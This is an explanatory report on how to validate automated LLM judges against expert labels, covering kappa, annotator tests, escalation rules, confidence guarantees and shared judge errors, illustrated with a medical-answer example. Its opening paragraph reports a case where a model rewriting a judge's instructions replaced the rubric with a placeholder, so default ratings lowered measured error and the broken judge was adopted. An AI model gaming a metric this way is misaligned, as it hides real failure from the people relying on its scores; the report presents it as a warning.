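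Testing a judge on held-back items doesn't help if the measure is bad. Wahi had one model repeatedly rewrite the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the surrounding software silently replaced each missing rating with a 3. Because 3 was close to the engineers' average rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder. A constant 3 would probably have had a similarly low error on held-back items.

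### What agreement and kappa leave out

Kappa exposes a judge like that. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept its own share of acceptances but handed them out at random:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the doctors' model, the experts accept 80% of the answers and the judge accepts 82%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.69) ÷ (1 − 0.69), or about 0.68. For a judge that accepts everything, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0. The judge that always gave a 3 would also have a kappa of 0.

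Correcting for chance can greatly reduce the measured agreement between real judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares judges with one another, not with people. In one set of verdicts on Hindi text, raw agreement is 75%, but the chance-corrected value is −0.03.

But kappa still combines two kinds of error that can have very different consequences. Each judge in this table scores the same 10,000 answers, 2,000 of which are incorrect.

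| Judge | Sensitivity | False-accept rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| The developer's judge | 95% | 30% | 90% | 0.68 |
| Never rejects a correct answer | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Never accepts an incorrect answer | 87.5% | 0% | 90% | 0.74 |

The last two judges have the same agreement and fairly similar kappas, but one passes 1,000 wrong answers to doctors and the other passes none.

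Kappa also depends on the mix of answers. For the improved model, with 95% of its answers correct, the same judge's kappa falls to 0.50 even though agreement rises. The judge would then fail a threshold such as "kappa above 0.6" that it had passed before. Low values need careful interpretation for the same reason. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three annotators reached chance-corrected values of only 0.09 to 0.14 but all ranked the three experimental settings in the same order. The automated judges were consistent with one another but not with the annotators, so agreement among judges can't replace expert labels.

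Graded scores need weighted kappa, which penalises a miss by its distance, usually squared, so that giving a 1 in place of a 5 counts much more than giving a 4. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a judge that matched five experts' combined score exactly only 67% of the time on a five-level scale, but had a weighted kappa of 0.84. The same study shows how to calculate an uncertainty interval when checks aren't independent. For another score, the judge made 892 checks on only 135 submissions, and errors on the same submission tend to occur together. The researchers therefore resampled whole submissions and obtained a kappa of 0.82, plus or minus 0.05.

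*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) surveyed 24 papers and found that researchers often report rank correlations for graded scores. A rank correlation shows whether two raters put items in the same order, but ignores how far apart they place them. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts grade six models' answers to 413 management problems, then had an automated judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, do the same. The judge's rankings correlated more strongly with an individual expert's (0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings did with each other (0.34 to 0.43). But the judge scored the best and worst models 1.8 points apart on a five-point scale, while the experts scored them 1.1 points apart. It gave the best model 4.54 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72 where they gave 3.04.

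### Validity varies within one task

A judge's overall score can average criteria it handles well with criteria it handles badly. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and three language models rate 200 conversations in which one person offers support for another's problem. The raters used 21 criteria from four published or new rating schemes. Across the criteria, weighted kappa between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60.

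The experts' agreement with one another varied about as much, from 0.11 to 0.84, and was mostly high or low on the same criteria. They agreed well on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77), which anyone can see in the text, and poorly on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Disagreement among experts limits how well any judge can score, but a developer can also use the comparison to find vague criteria and rewrite them before attributing low agreement to the judge.

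Agreement between automated judges and humans varies as widely across safety criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examines replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa was 0.97 for failing to refer the user to help and 0.34 for embellishing. The vote did no better than the best single judge, Gemini, which had a kappa of 0.75.

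An expert can mark every criterion in one reading of an answer, so producing a separate figure for each criterion takes little extra time. However, some of these figures may rest on few examples. If only 5% of answers contain a dosing error, a random sample of 400 will include about 20 such answers, and the confidence interval for the share of them that the judge misses will be very wide.

Comparing the judge's agreement with an expert to the agreement between two experts is useful, but it can hide real faults in the judge. Alnasser and colleagues' judge did poorly at classifying whether a model had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. Its kappa with the first expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts, and the researchers suggest that the distinction itself is hard. But on replies where both experts chose the same category, the judge matched them only 45%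 of the time, against 84% to 96% for the other three aspects, so the difficulty of the distinction probably doesn't fully explain its errors. Merging the four categories into two, kept or dropped, raised the match to 85%.

In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared judges with experts and finds agreement from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as agreement. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A developer that validates its judge against only one expert could also reach quite different conclusions depending on which expert it chooses. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test built on intelligence reports, the same judge matched two analysts 80% and 75% of the time and a third, stricter one 63%.

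### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures shows whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a yes-or-no test for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator then leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person better matches the remaining people's labels. For each person left out, this gives the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge.

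The judge beats a person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a tolerance. Calderon and colleagues include the tolerance because the judge costs less, and they set it at 20 percentage points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

On nine of the ten data sets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. Results again varied by criterion. When the task was to describe photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but did poorly on shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. *LEXam* (2025), a set of law exam questions, applies the test with no tolerance. It compares a group of automated judges with each of three legal experts in turn, and the group came closer than the expert to the average of the other two experts on 34 to 37 of 50 answers.

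The tolerance creates a serious weakness when most answers are correct. Suppose three flawless experts label 100 answers from the improved doctors' model, 95 of them correct, and the judge accepts everything. The judge does at least as well as each expert on 95% of the answers, and each expert does at least as well as the judge on 100%. That difference is well within the 20-point tolerance, so the test counts the judge as beating all three experts despite its false-accept rate of 100%. A developer in this position should use the variant that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

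When experts often disagree, by contrast, the comparison becomes noisy and even a good judge will tend to fail. Calderon and colleagues see some value in such failures, because they may point to unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators.

The test also needs the same people to label every item, which busy specialists may not manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recalculates the chance-corrected agreement. The judge passes if the substitution raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Because this margin shrinks as the experts agree more, the judge that accepts everything would fail against flawless experts.

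Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets, including 11 that older tests couldn't be used on. Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and data set. With the best of five prompting methods for each judge, the count rose to 95, though choosing the method after seeing the results probably inflates that figure. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They advise against using it when chance-corrected agreement among the human labels is below 0.2, because the humans then agree too little to give the judge a shared standard to match.

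Both tests measure how closely a judge resembles a typical expert, not how many wrong answers it accepts. They also use up labels quickly. With three labels per answer, the developer's 400 judgments would cover only 133 answers, about 27 of them incorrect, and the standard error of the false-accept rate would grow from 5 to 9 percentage points.

### Choosing which items to label

Because validation labels are expensive, some researchers select which items to label instead of relying on a single random sample. In *Metric Match*, Unell and colleagues' method, several other language models score every output, and the evaluator measures how well the judge agrees with them over the whole set. The evaluator then draws 20 random samples and picks the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure. Experts label only that sample. The method assumes that a sample representative of the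 judge's agreement with other models is also representative of its agreement with people.

Across 75 combinations of judge, data set and criterion, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels, the method reduced the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels chosen by the method were as useful as 50 random ones, which saved $1,041.67 at an oncologist's rate. In single trials, however, the method beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, and close to half the time with 50 labels. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues), compared seven sampling methods and reports up to 41% better precision than random selection for one measure of agreement.

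These savings apply mainly to correlations and similar measures, and they are largest when there are very few labels. A developer who has 400 labels and wants to estimate a false-accept rate would gain little. Labels chosen this way also can't safely be reused as a random audit, because the method allows some bias in its estimates to reduce the typical error.

Labelling more of the answers that the judge rejected does little to improve the estimate of the false-accept rate, even though most of them are wrong. If experts labelled 200 rejected and 200 accepted answers, they would see about 170 wrong answers instead of 80, but the standard error would still be about 5 points once the two groups are weighted by size. The developer doesn't know how many of the 8,200 accepted answers are wrong, and labelling rejected answers doesn't help estimate that number. Proportional allocation lowers the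 standard error to 4.3 points, and the best possible split is hardly better.

### Why a judge can't be corrected without labels

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the usual model of pairwise comparisons, a known bias such as a preference for long answers can't be estimated from the judge's own verdicts and subtracted. When long answers keep winning, they may be better or the judge may favor length, and both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Scores that a program reports as "debiased" therefore rest on an assumption that length and quality are unrelated. For the doctors' model that could easily be false, because a longer answer may cover more of what a doctor needs to know.

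Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to show the judge short and long versions of the same content, so that any preference must come from length. The other is to check on a few trusted labels whether the correction brings the judge closer to them. With at least ten labels for each combination of judge, bias and task, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 trials, although the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Correction helped five cheap judges a lot but did not help the strongest judges.

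Where people and the judge have scored the same items, an evaluator can estimate several biases at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, who work at the AI Security Institute, describe each score as a sum of effects:

score = baseline + grader + tested model + (grader × tested model)

The grader term shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient overall than people. The last term shows whether the judge favours a particular model's answers, perhaps because the two are from the same family. Each estimate has an interval, and an evaluator can treat the judge as equivalent to a person if the whole interval falls within a range of differences too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data, which doesn't establish how many human labels the method needs in practice.

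### When a validation expires

A validation result applies only to the judge tested, the kind of task and the models whose answers the experts read. The AI Security Institute's article *LLM judges on trial* recommends that evaluators establish a judge's reliability "for the specific task at hand". NIST's draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* covers automated testing more broadly. There seems to be no agreed timetable for repeating the validation, so developers have to set their own based on what can change, such as the judge, the task or the models.

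A new judge version is the most obvious change, but a new prompt or new settings can matter as much. A new model under test is easier to overlook. The same judging procedure can have different error rates for different models, although the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts consistency across models among the strengths of automated evaluation. In Arnal and colleagues' study, the judge's average score was off by 0.08 points for Claude Opus 4.8, a model in the middle of their ranking, and by 0.40 for the strongest model, so validating the judge only on Claude Opus 4.8 would have missed the larger error.

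Automated judges can perform worse on new tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78. When the researchers altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24.

For the doctors' model, a workable schedule might look like this, at half an hour per label:

| What has changed | Check | New expert time |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or settings | Run the new judge on a stored set of labelled answers | None at first |
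| The model under test | Label 200 random answers from the new model | 100 hours, shared with its random audit |
| The tasks or the rubric | Repeat the validation with 400 labels | 200 hours |
| Nothing, but three months have passed | Label 50 random answers | 25 hours |

The stored set lets the developer run the most frequent check with almost no new expert work, but it becomes less reliable over time. Each time the developer uses it to choose between judges, it becomes more like a tuning set, and some of its labels will become wrong as medical guidelines change. The developer should regularly replace part of it with answers from the quarterly samples.

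Even with 200 fresh labels, a large increase in the judge's false-accept rate can easily go undetected. About 40 of the labeled answers are incorrect, and if the rate had risen from 30% to 50%, a standard comparison with the original study would detect the change only a little more than half the time. For a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, only about ten of the labeled answers would be incorrect, too few to detect anything but a very large increase.

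A developer has reason to check the judge early if it starts returning verdicts that the software can't read, or if its acceptance rate shifts when neither the model nor the tasks have changed. The developer can also mix in a few answers that experts have already marked wrong and watch whether the judge starts accepting them. If the judge still agrees with the experts 90% of the time, the quarterly sample of 50 should contain about five disagreements. Ten or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so that many should prompt a full validation.

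## Sending doubtful and disputed items to experts

A validation study measures how often a developer's judge errs, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Escalation is an attempt to find them. A rule marks some items as doubtful or disputed and sends them to an expert, while the judge's verdict stands on the rest.

### How an escalation rule works

The developer first gives every verdict a doubt score. To do this, the developer can ask the judge how sure it is, run the judge several times and count how often the verdict changes, or compare several judges. Experts then label a random sample of items to measure how often the judge errs at each level of doubt. The developer uses these error rates to pick a threshold. The judge decides the items below it, and experts decide the rest. Coverage is the share of items the judge decides. It means little without the error rate on those items,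 because a developer can raise coverage to 100% by tolerating any error rate.

Suppose the developer of the doctors' model sorts its 10,000 verdicts into three groups. (The figures are again fictional.)

| Judge's doubt | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Wrong acceptances among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 300 | 120 |
| Moderate | 3,000 | 400 | 220 |
| Low | 6,000 | 300 | 260 |

Escalating the high-doubt group would lower the error rate on the remaining items from 10% to 7.8%, at 90% coverage. To reach 5%, the developer would have to escalate the moderate group too. Coverage would then be 60%, and the experts would need 2,000 hours, ten times what the developer can pay for.

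With 400 labels it can't cover even the high-doubt group, so it has to choose again:

| Experts label 400 outputs drawn at random from | Judge errors they find, on average | Wrong acceptances among them |
|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 outputs | 40 | 24 |
| the 1,800 that the judge rejected | 89 | 0 |
| the 1,000 high-doubt outputs | 120 | 48 |
| the 600 high-doubt outputs that the judge accepted | 80 | 80 |

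Reviewing rejections finds none of the 600 wrong acceptances, which are the errors that reach doctors. Drawing from the high-doubt group finds more errors in total, and twice as many wrong acceptances as a random draw. If wrong acceptances matter most, the developer should review only the doubtful answers that the judge accepted, even though this finds fewer errors in total. That would still leave 520 wrong acceptances, half of them in the low-doubt group, which no escalation rule would send to experts.

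### Guarantees of agreement with people

A threshold that worked on a small labelled sample may have worked by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduced a way to choose a threshold with a guarantee. The user sets a target, such as at most 10% disagreement with people on the items the judge decides, and a level of certainty, such as 90%. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, at which the judge decides only the items where its confidence is highest, and loosens it step by step. At each step it counts the disagreements among the labelled items the judge would decide and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. It stops before that limit exceeds the target.

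The limit is stricter than the target error rate because the judge may do well on the labelled items by luck. If the judge would decide 100 of these items, the developer can claim an error rate below 10% with 90% certainty only if at most five of those verdicts are wrong.

In a test on summaries with 500 labelled comparisons, the procedure met a 90% agreement target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A threshold for GPT-4 that simply matched the error rate in the labelled sample met the target only 47.5% of the time.

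The guarantee holds for almost any doubt score, but a poor score leaves the judge with few items to decide. Jung and colleagues proposed "simulated annotators" to improve the score. They show the judge five examples of how one person chose between pairs of answers, then ask for a verdict on a new pair. They repeat this with examples from four other people and average the judge's probabilities. If the five verdicts differ, confidence is low. On one data set this cut GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.22 to 0.10. Much of the gain may come from repeated prompting rather than imitating different people, since examples with randomly assigned labels cut the error to 0.11.

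They also arranged judges in a cascade, in which a cheap model, Mistral-7B, judges each item first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the item goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 is also below its threshold, to GPT-4. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the cascade decided 79.1% of the items and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of the decisions. GPT-4 alone, judging every item, agreed with people about 78% of the time.

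No judge in the cascade was sure enough about the other 20.9% of items, so the procedure leaves them undecided. If the developer working with doctors had to send the same share to experts, it would need 2,090 labels, more than five times its budget. And 80% agreement still allows one wrong verdict in five, which may be tolerable for comparing chatbots but hardly for medical advice.

Several groups extended the approach in 2026. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two results, so a judge that merely picks whichever answer comes first ends up close to 50% and counts as unsure. To set the threshold for a 10% error target, it adds 0.1 for each correct verdict on a labelled item, subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one, and chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the total at 1 or more. One hundred decided items with nine errors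 would pass, since 9.1 − 8.1 = 1.

*Trust or Escalate* would allow only five errors there because its guarantee is stronger. SCOPE keeps the error rate within the target on average over many possible labelled samples. *Trust or Escalate*, the older method, keeps it within the target for the one sample a developer has, with a chosen level of confidence.

SCOPE's error rates stayed just below 10% in tests with four open-weight judges, but the share of items the judges could decide varied widely. On MT-Bench it ranged from 25% for the weakest judge to 54% for Llama 3.1 70B, and on the easier RewardBench from 59% to 98%. With the permitted error rate lowered to 5%, the Llama judge could decide only 7% of the MT-Bench items. The method also requires the judge's internal probabilities and works only for choosing between two answers, so it wouldn't directly fit the doctors' model.

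Other successors try to leave fewer items undecided. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items through a second, different evaluation before leaving them undecided. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sets the threshold on a joint vote of several judges. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) first narrows many candidate answers to a shortlist, then either certifies one or escalates. However, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum share of items that any such procedure must leave undecided in certain structured tasks, and identifies cases in which no guarantee is possible.

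All these guarantees assume that the labelled items and the later ones come from the same source, as if shuffled together. A new task can break that assumption. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that a judge may still rank answers correctly on a new task while a score of 0.8 no longer means an 80% chance of being right. Thresholds depend on that meaning. Changing the model under test may cause fewer problems. Jung and colleagues set their thresholds on some models' answers and applied them to other models' answers, and the guarantee held more than 90% of the time, although all the conversations came from the same website. However, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that when a judge's measured error rates were reused for a new model, even moderate differences between the models distorted the corrected scores, especially in comparisons.

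The guarantees also count every disagreement equally. The doctors' judge already agrees with experts 90% of the time, so a 10% error target would let it decide roughly nine items in ten, including 480 of the 600 wrong acceptances. The developer could avoid this by setting a separate, stricter threshold for answers the judge accepts.

### Stated confidence, repeated sampling and other models

Asking a judge how sure it is takes almost no effort, but the answer is often useless. Researchers measure a doubt signal by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, stated confidence scored between 0.45 and 0.50, while their two-order method scored 0.69 to 0.82. The fictional doubt score above has an AUROC of 0.69. GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence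 reached only 0.55 in Jung and colleagues' study. These judges are old or small, but newer ones have similar trouble, as the dice experiment below illustrates.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that consistency across repeated answers separates right from wrong about twice as well as stated confidence, but takes roughly ten times as much compute. The extra compute costs little compared with expert labels. At a cent per verdict, running the doctors' judge ten times on all 10,000 answers would cost $1,000, as much as four oncologist labels that take half an hour each.

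But repeating a question only flags items on which the judge's answers vary. A judge that has learned a guideline that was later withdrawn will apply it every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) analyses 265,000 samples on hard science and mathematics questions and describes consistency as a positive but weak sign of accuracy.

A second model might catch errors that the first makes with confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the first model's answer and calculates how improbable the wording is. On MMLU questions, this predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs of models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers on which a model's own outputs varied least, other models disagreed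 more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. A developer can save money by consulting a second model only when the first is uncertain, but will then miss some of the errors that the second could reveal.

The signals can also complement one another. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines three warning signs for panels of judges, including how much a verdict changes when the input changes slightly. The combined score needs no expert labels, and it flagged some wrong verdicts even when the judges largely agreed.

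### Errors that judges share

Disagreement between judges can't reveal a mistake that they all make, and recent measurements suggest that such mistakes are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

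Ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, each right 91% to 93% of the time on one data set. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong.

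Choosing the second judge from another company may not help much. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. But in Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did with one another.

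Weaker models make different mistakes from stronger ones. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open-weight model's was only 0.07. But the small model is wrong in most of their disagreements. Suppose a judge that is right 92% of the time decides 10,000 comparisons and makes 800 errors. With the correlations that Hossain and colleagues found, an equally accurate second judge would disagree with about 650 of those decisions. Half of the 650 would be errors, so experts who reviewed them would find about 320 errors and miss around 480. A small model that is right 66% of the time would expose about 440 errors, but experts would have to read nearly 3,500 disputed items to find them.

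Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a cheap judge model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets and compared its verdicts with those of three ordinary language models. The other models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. With a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Human raters had also disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

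This overlap limits what cascades can achieve. When Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev's verdicts for items on which its confidence was high and sent the rest to one of the ordinary models, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable threshold. Cascades often cut the cost by more than half, so they are a good way to save money on judges, but escalating to another model is a poor substitute for escalating to a person.

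Training on a model's labels may make confident errors more common. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments, using labels from either crowd workers or a language model. Classifiers trained on human labels had a confidence above 0.90 in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Many of the classifiers trained on model labels were at least as accurate overall, but a moderation team that reviews only low-confidence comments would see fewer of their mistakes. The study tested classifiers rather than judges, but a developer that trains a small judge on a larger one's verdicts could well have the same problem.

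Random audits don't depend on any of these signals. In the doctors' example, labeling a random 100 of the 6,000 low-doubt verdicts would find about five errors, four of them wrong acceptances. That is a low yield, but escalation would find none of these errors.

### Judge ignorance and expert disagreement

Some doubtful items would waste an expert's time. People disagreed more about the comparisons that Jung and colleagues' procedure left undecided. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority on those, compared with 90.2% on the ones that the judges decided. If qualified doctors are evenly split on whether an answer is correct, another label won't settle the matter. A label could help a great deal if the doctors would agree but the judge can't predict their answer.

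Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these two cases. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would divide, for example 70% "correct" and 30% "incorrect". A regression on the labels already collected estimates how far to trust that prediction and expresses the trust as a number of labels. The method then adds any real labels for the item. The resulting uncertainty, measured as entropy, is the sum of two parts:

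total uncertainty = expected expert disagreement + judge ignorance

Three invented answers show how the parts can differ. In each case, the judge's prediction counts as five labels, close to the value Lail found on real data.

| Judge's prediction and labels so far | Total uncertainty (bits) | Expert disagreement | Judge ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% correct, no labels | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
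| 50% correct, ten labels, evenly split | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 90% correct, no labels | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Ten experts have already examined the second answer, so an eleventh would add little. The third looks fairly safe only because the judge predicts that it is, and nobody has checked. A rule based on total uncertainty would still give the first two answers equal priority and the third the lowest.

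Lail first tested the method on dice, where the true probabilities are known exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, some very informative and some empty, and predicted how often each side would come up. The randomness of a die stood for expert disagreement, and up to ten rolls served as labels. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the real error and only 0.08 with the die's randomness. The estimate of disagreement correlated 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. As they should, estimated ignorance fell from 0.19 to 0.05 as rolls accumulated, and estimated disagreement barely changed.

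The model's stated confidence did not track its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was good enough to make the predictions almost perfect. Escalating the dice with the lowest confidence did no better than choosing at random.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail gave the method zero to ten of these labels per pair and let each escalation rule choose a tenth of the pairs for further labels. Lail then measured how much closer the estimates came to the split of opinion in held-out labels.

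| Which pairs to escalate | Error removed (units) |
|---|---|
| Highest judge ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But simply labelling the items with the fewest labels did about as well as ranking by ignorance, and the difference of 0.7 units is well within the noise. This is because the pairs were all about equally unfamiliar to the judge, so the estimate of ignorance mostly followed the number of labels.

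The 15.0 figure is also exploratory. Lail had planned to test a closely related score, which removed 12.7 units. The interval for that score's advantage over total uncertainty included zero. The dice experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated, but it didn't show that separating them saves labels.

For now, a developer can get most of the demonstrated benefit without the model by labelling each doubtful item once before paying for second opinions on any. That rule can't rank the items when none has a label yet. Lail's more elaborate method could help then if the judge is much more accurate on some subjects than others, but nobody seems to have tested it on such data.

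### What escalation does to an overall score

Like labels from rejected answers, labels from escalated items are not representative of the whole set. In the doctors' example, 66% of the high-doubt answers are correct, compared with 80% of all answers. Correcting the judge's score with 400 labels from the high-doubt group would, on average, move it from 82% to 82.2%, further from the true 80%.

The remedy is to choose items at random, with higher probabilities for doubtful ones, and to weight each label by one over its item's probability of being chosen. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to find the best of many models from a stream of prompts. Its method is more likely to request a label when the models' answers differ, and a labeled prompt that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten prompts.

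Turrin and colleagues' method never requests a label when all the models give the same answer. This is harmless for comparing models, because such a prompt can't show which one is better. It would be a serious flaw for measuring a model's accuracy, since all the models might give the same wrong answer.

Weighting can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the developer draws 300 labels from the 1,000 high-doubt answers and 100 from the other 9,000. Each of those 100 labels then represents 90 answers, and the standard error of the estimated share of correct answers is 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain random audit of the same size. Combining the labels with the judge's verdicts would recover some of the lost precision.

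### Using disagreement to improve the instructions

A disputed item may also be a sign that the rubric is unclear. The doctors' rubric might have no rule for grading an answer that recommends the right drug but omits a common interaction. Deciding each such case separately uses up expert labels, whereas adding one sentence to the rubric could settle all of them.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, using a project that classifies what tutors do in online mathematics lessons. Two education experts had written a codebook with definitions and examples of 29 teaching moves, and had spent six months improving it. The researchers had six models from different companies apply the first version to 6,595 tutor remarks. They then picked remarks on which the models disagreed and compared three ways for the experts to help revise the codebook. In each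 case, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the revised text.

| Codebook | Models' accuracy against expert labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% | – |
| Experts check and edit proposed revisions | 53.7% at best | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions about unclear rules | 60.5% at best | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own final version | 57.8% | six months of project work |

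Labelling with explanations worked best. Each expert labelled 60 remarks without seeing the models' answers, and the gains were largest for the teaching moves on which the models had disagreed most. Having experts edit a model's proposals, probably the most obvious way to use them, achieved almost nothing.

The comparison between three hours and six months overstates the time saved. The experts did the short tasks after finishing the long project, so they already knew the material thoroughly, and people new to the task might need much longer. The long project also produced the labels that He and colleagues used for scoring. The evidence comes from a single project with two experts.

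Still, the doctors' developer would have enough expert time for a trial. Reviewing 120 disputed answers would take 60 of its 200 expert hours, and a clearer rubric could improve the judge's verdicts on all 10,000 answers, including those no expert reads. The developer would then have to validate the judge again on answers not used in the revision. Unclear passages that every model misreads in the same way would cause no disagreement, so this method would miss them too.

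## How reliable the experts' own judgments are

The calculations so far treat the expert label as the truth, but experts make mistakes, and even a few mistakes can badly distort a validation study. If the developer's doctors misjudge 5% of the correct answers and 5% of the incorrect ones, they would reject 2,300 of the 10,000 answers, of which 1,900 are wrong and 400 are correct. The judge accepts 950 of those 2,300, so its false-accept rate would appear to be 41% when it is really 30%.

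### Why experts give different verdicts

Two doctors may grade the same answer differently because one of them slipped, for example by overlooking a drug interaction. They may also have read an unclear rubric differently. Or both may have understood everything and hold different opinions about what good care is, which is expert disagreement in the strict sense. A second look catches slips, and better instructions clear up misreadings. Differences of opinion don't need fixing, and the evaluator should report them.

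Two conflicting labels don't show why they conflict. One way to find out is to have the same expert grade some answers again a few weeks later, because an expert who contradicts an earlier verdict probably made a mistake or was never sure. In a study of breast biopsies, pathologists who saw the same slides twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline condition, only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite that result as a warning about their own data, in which no physician graded the same case twice.

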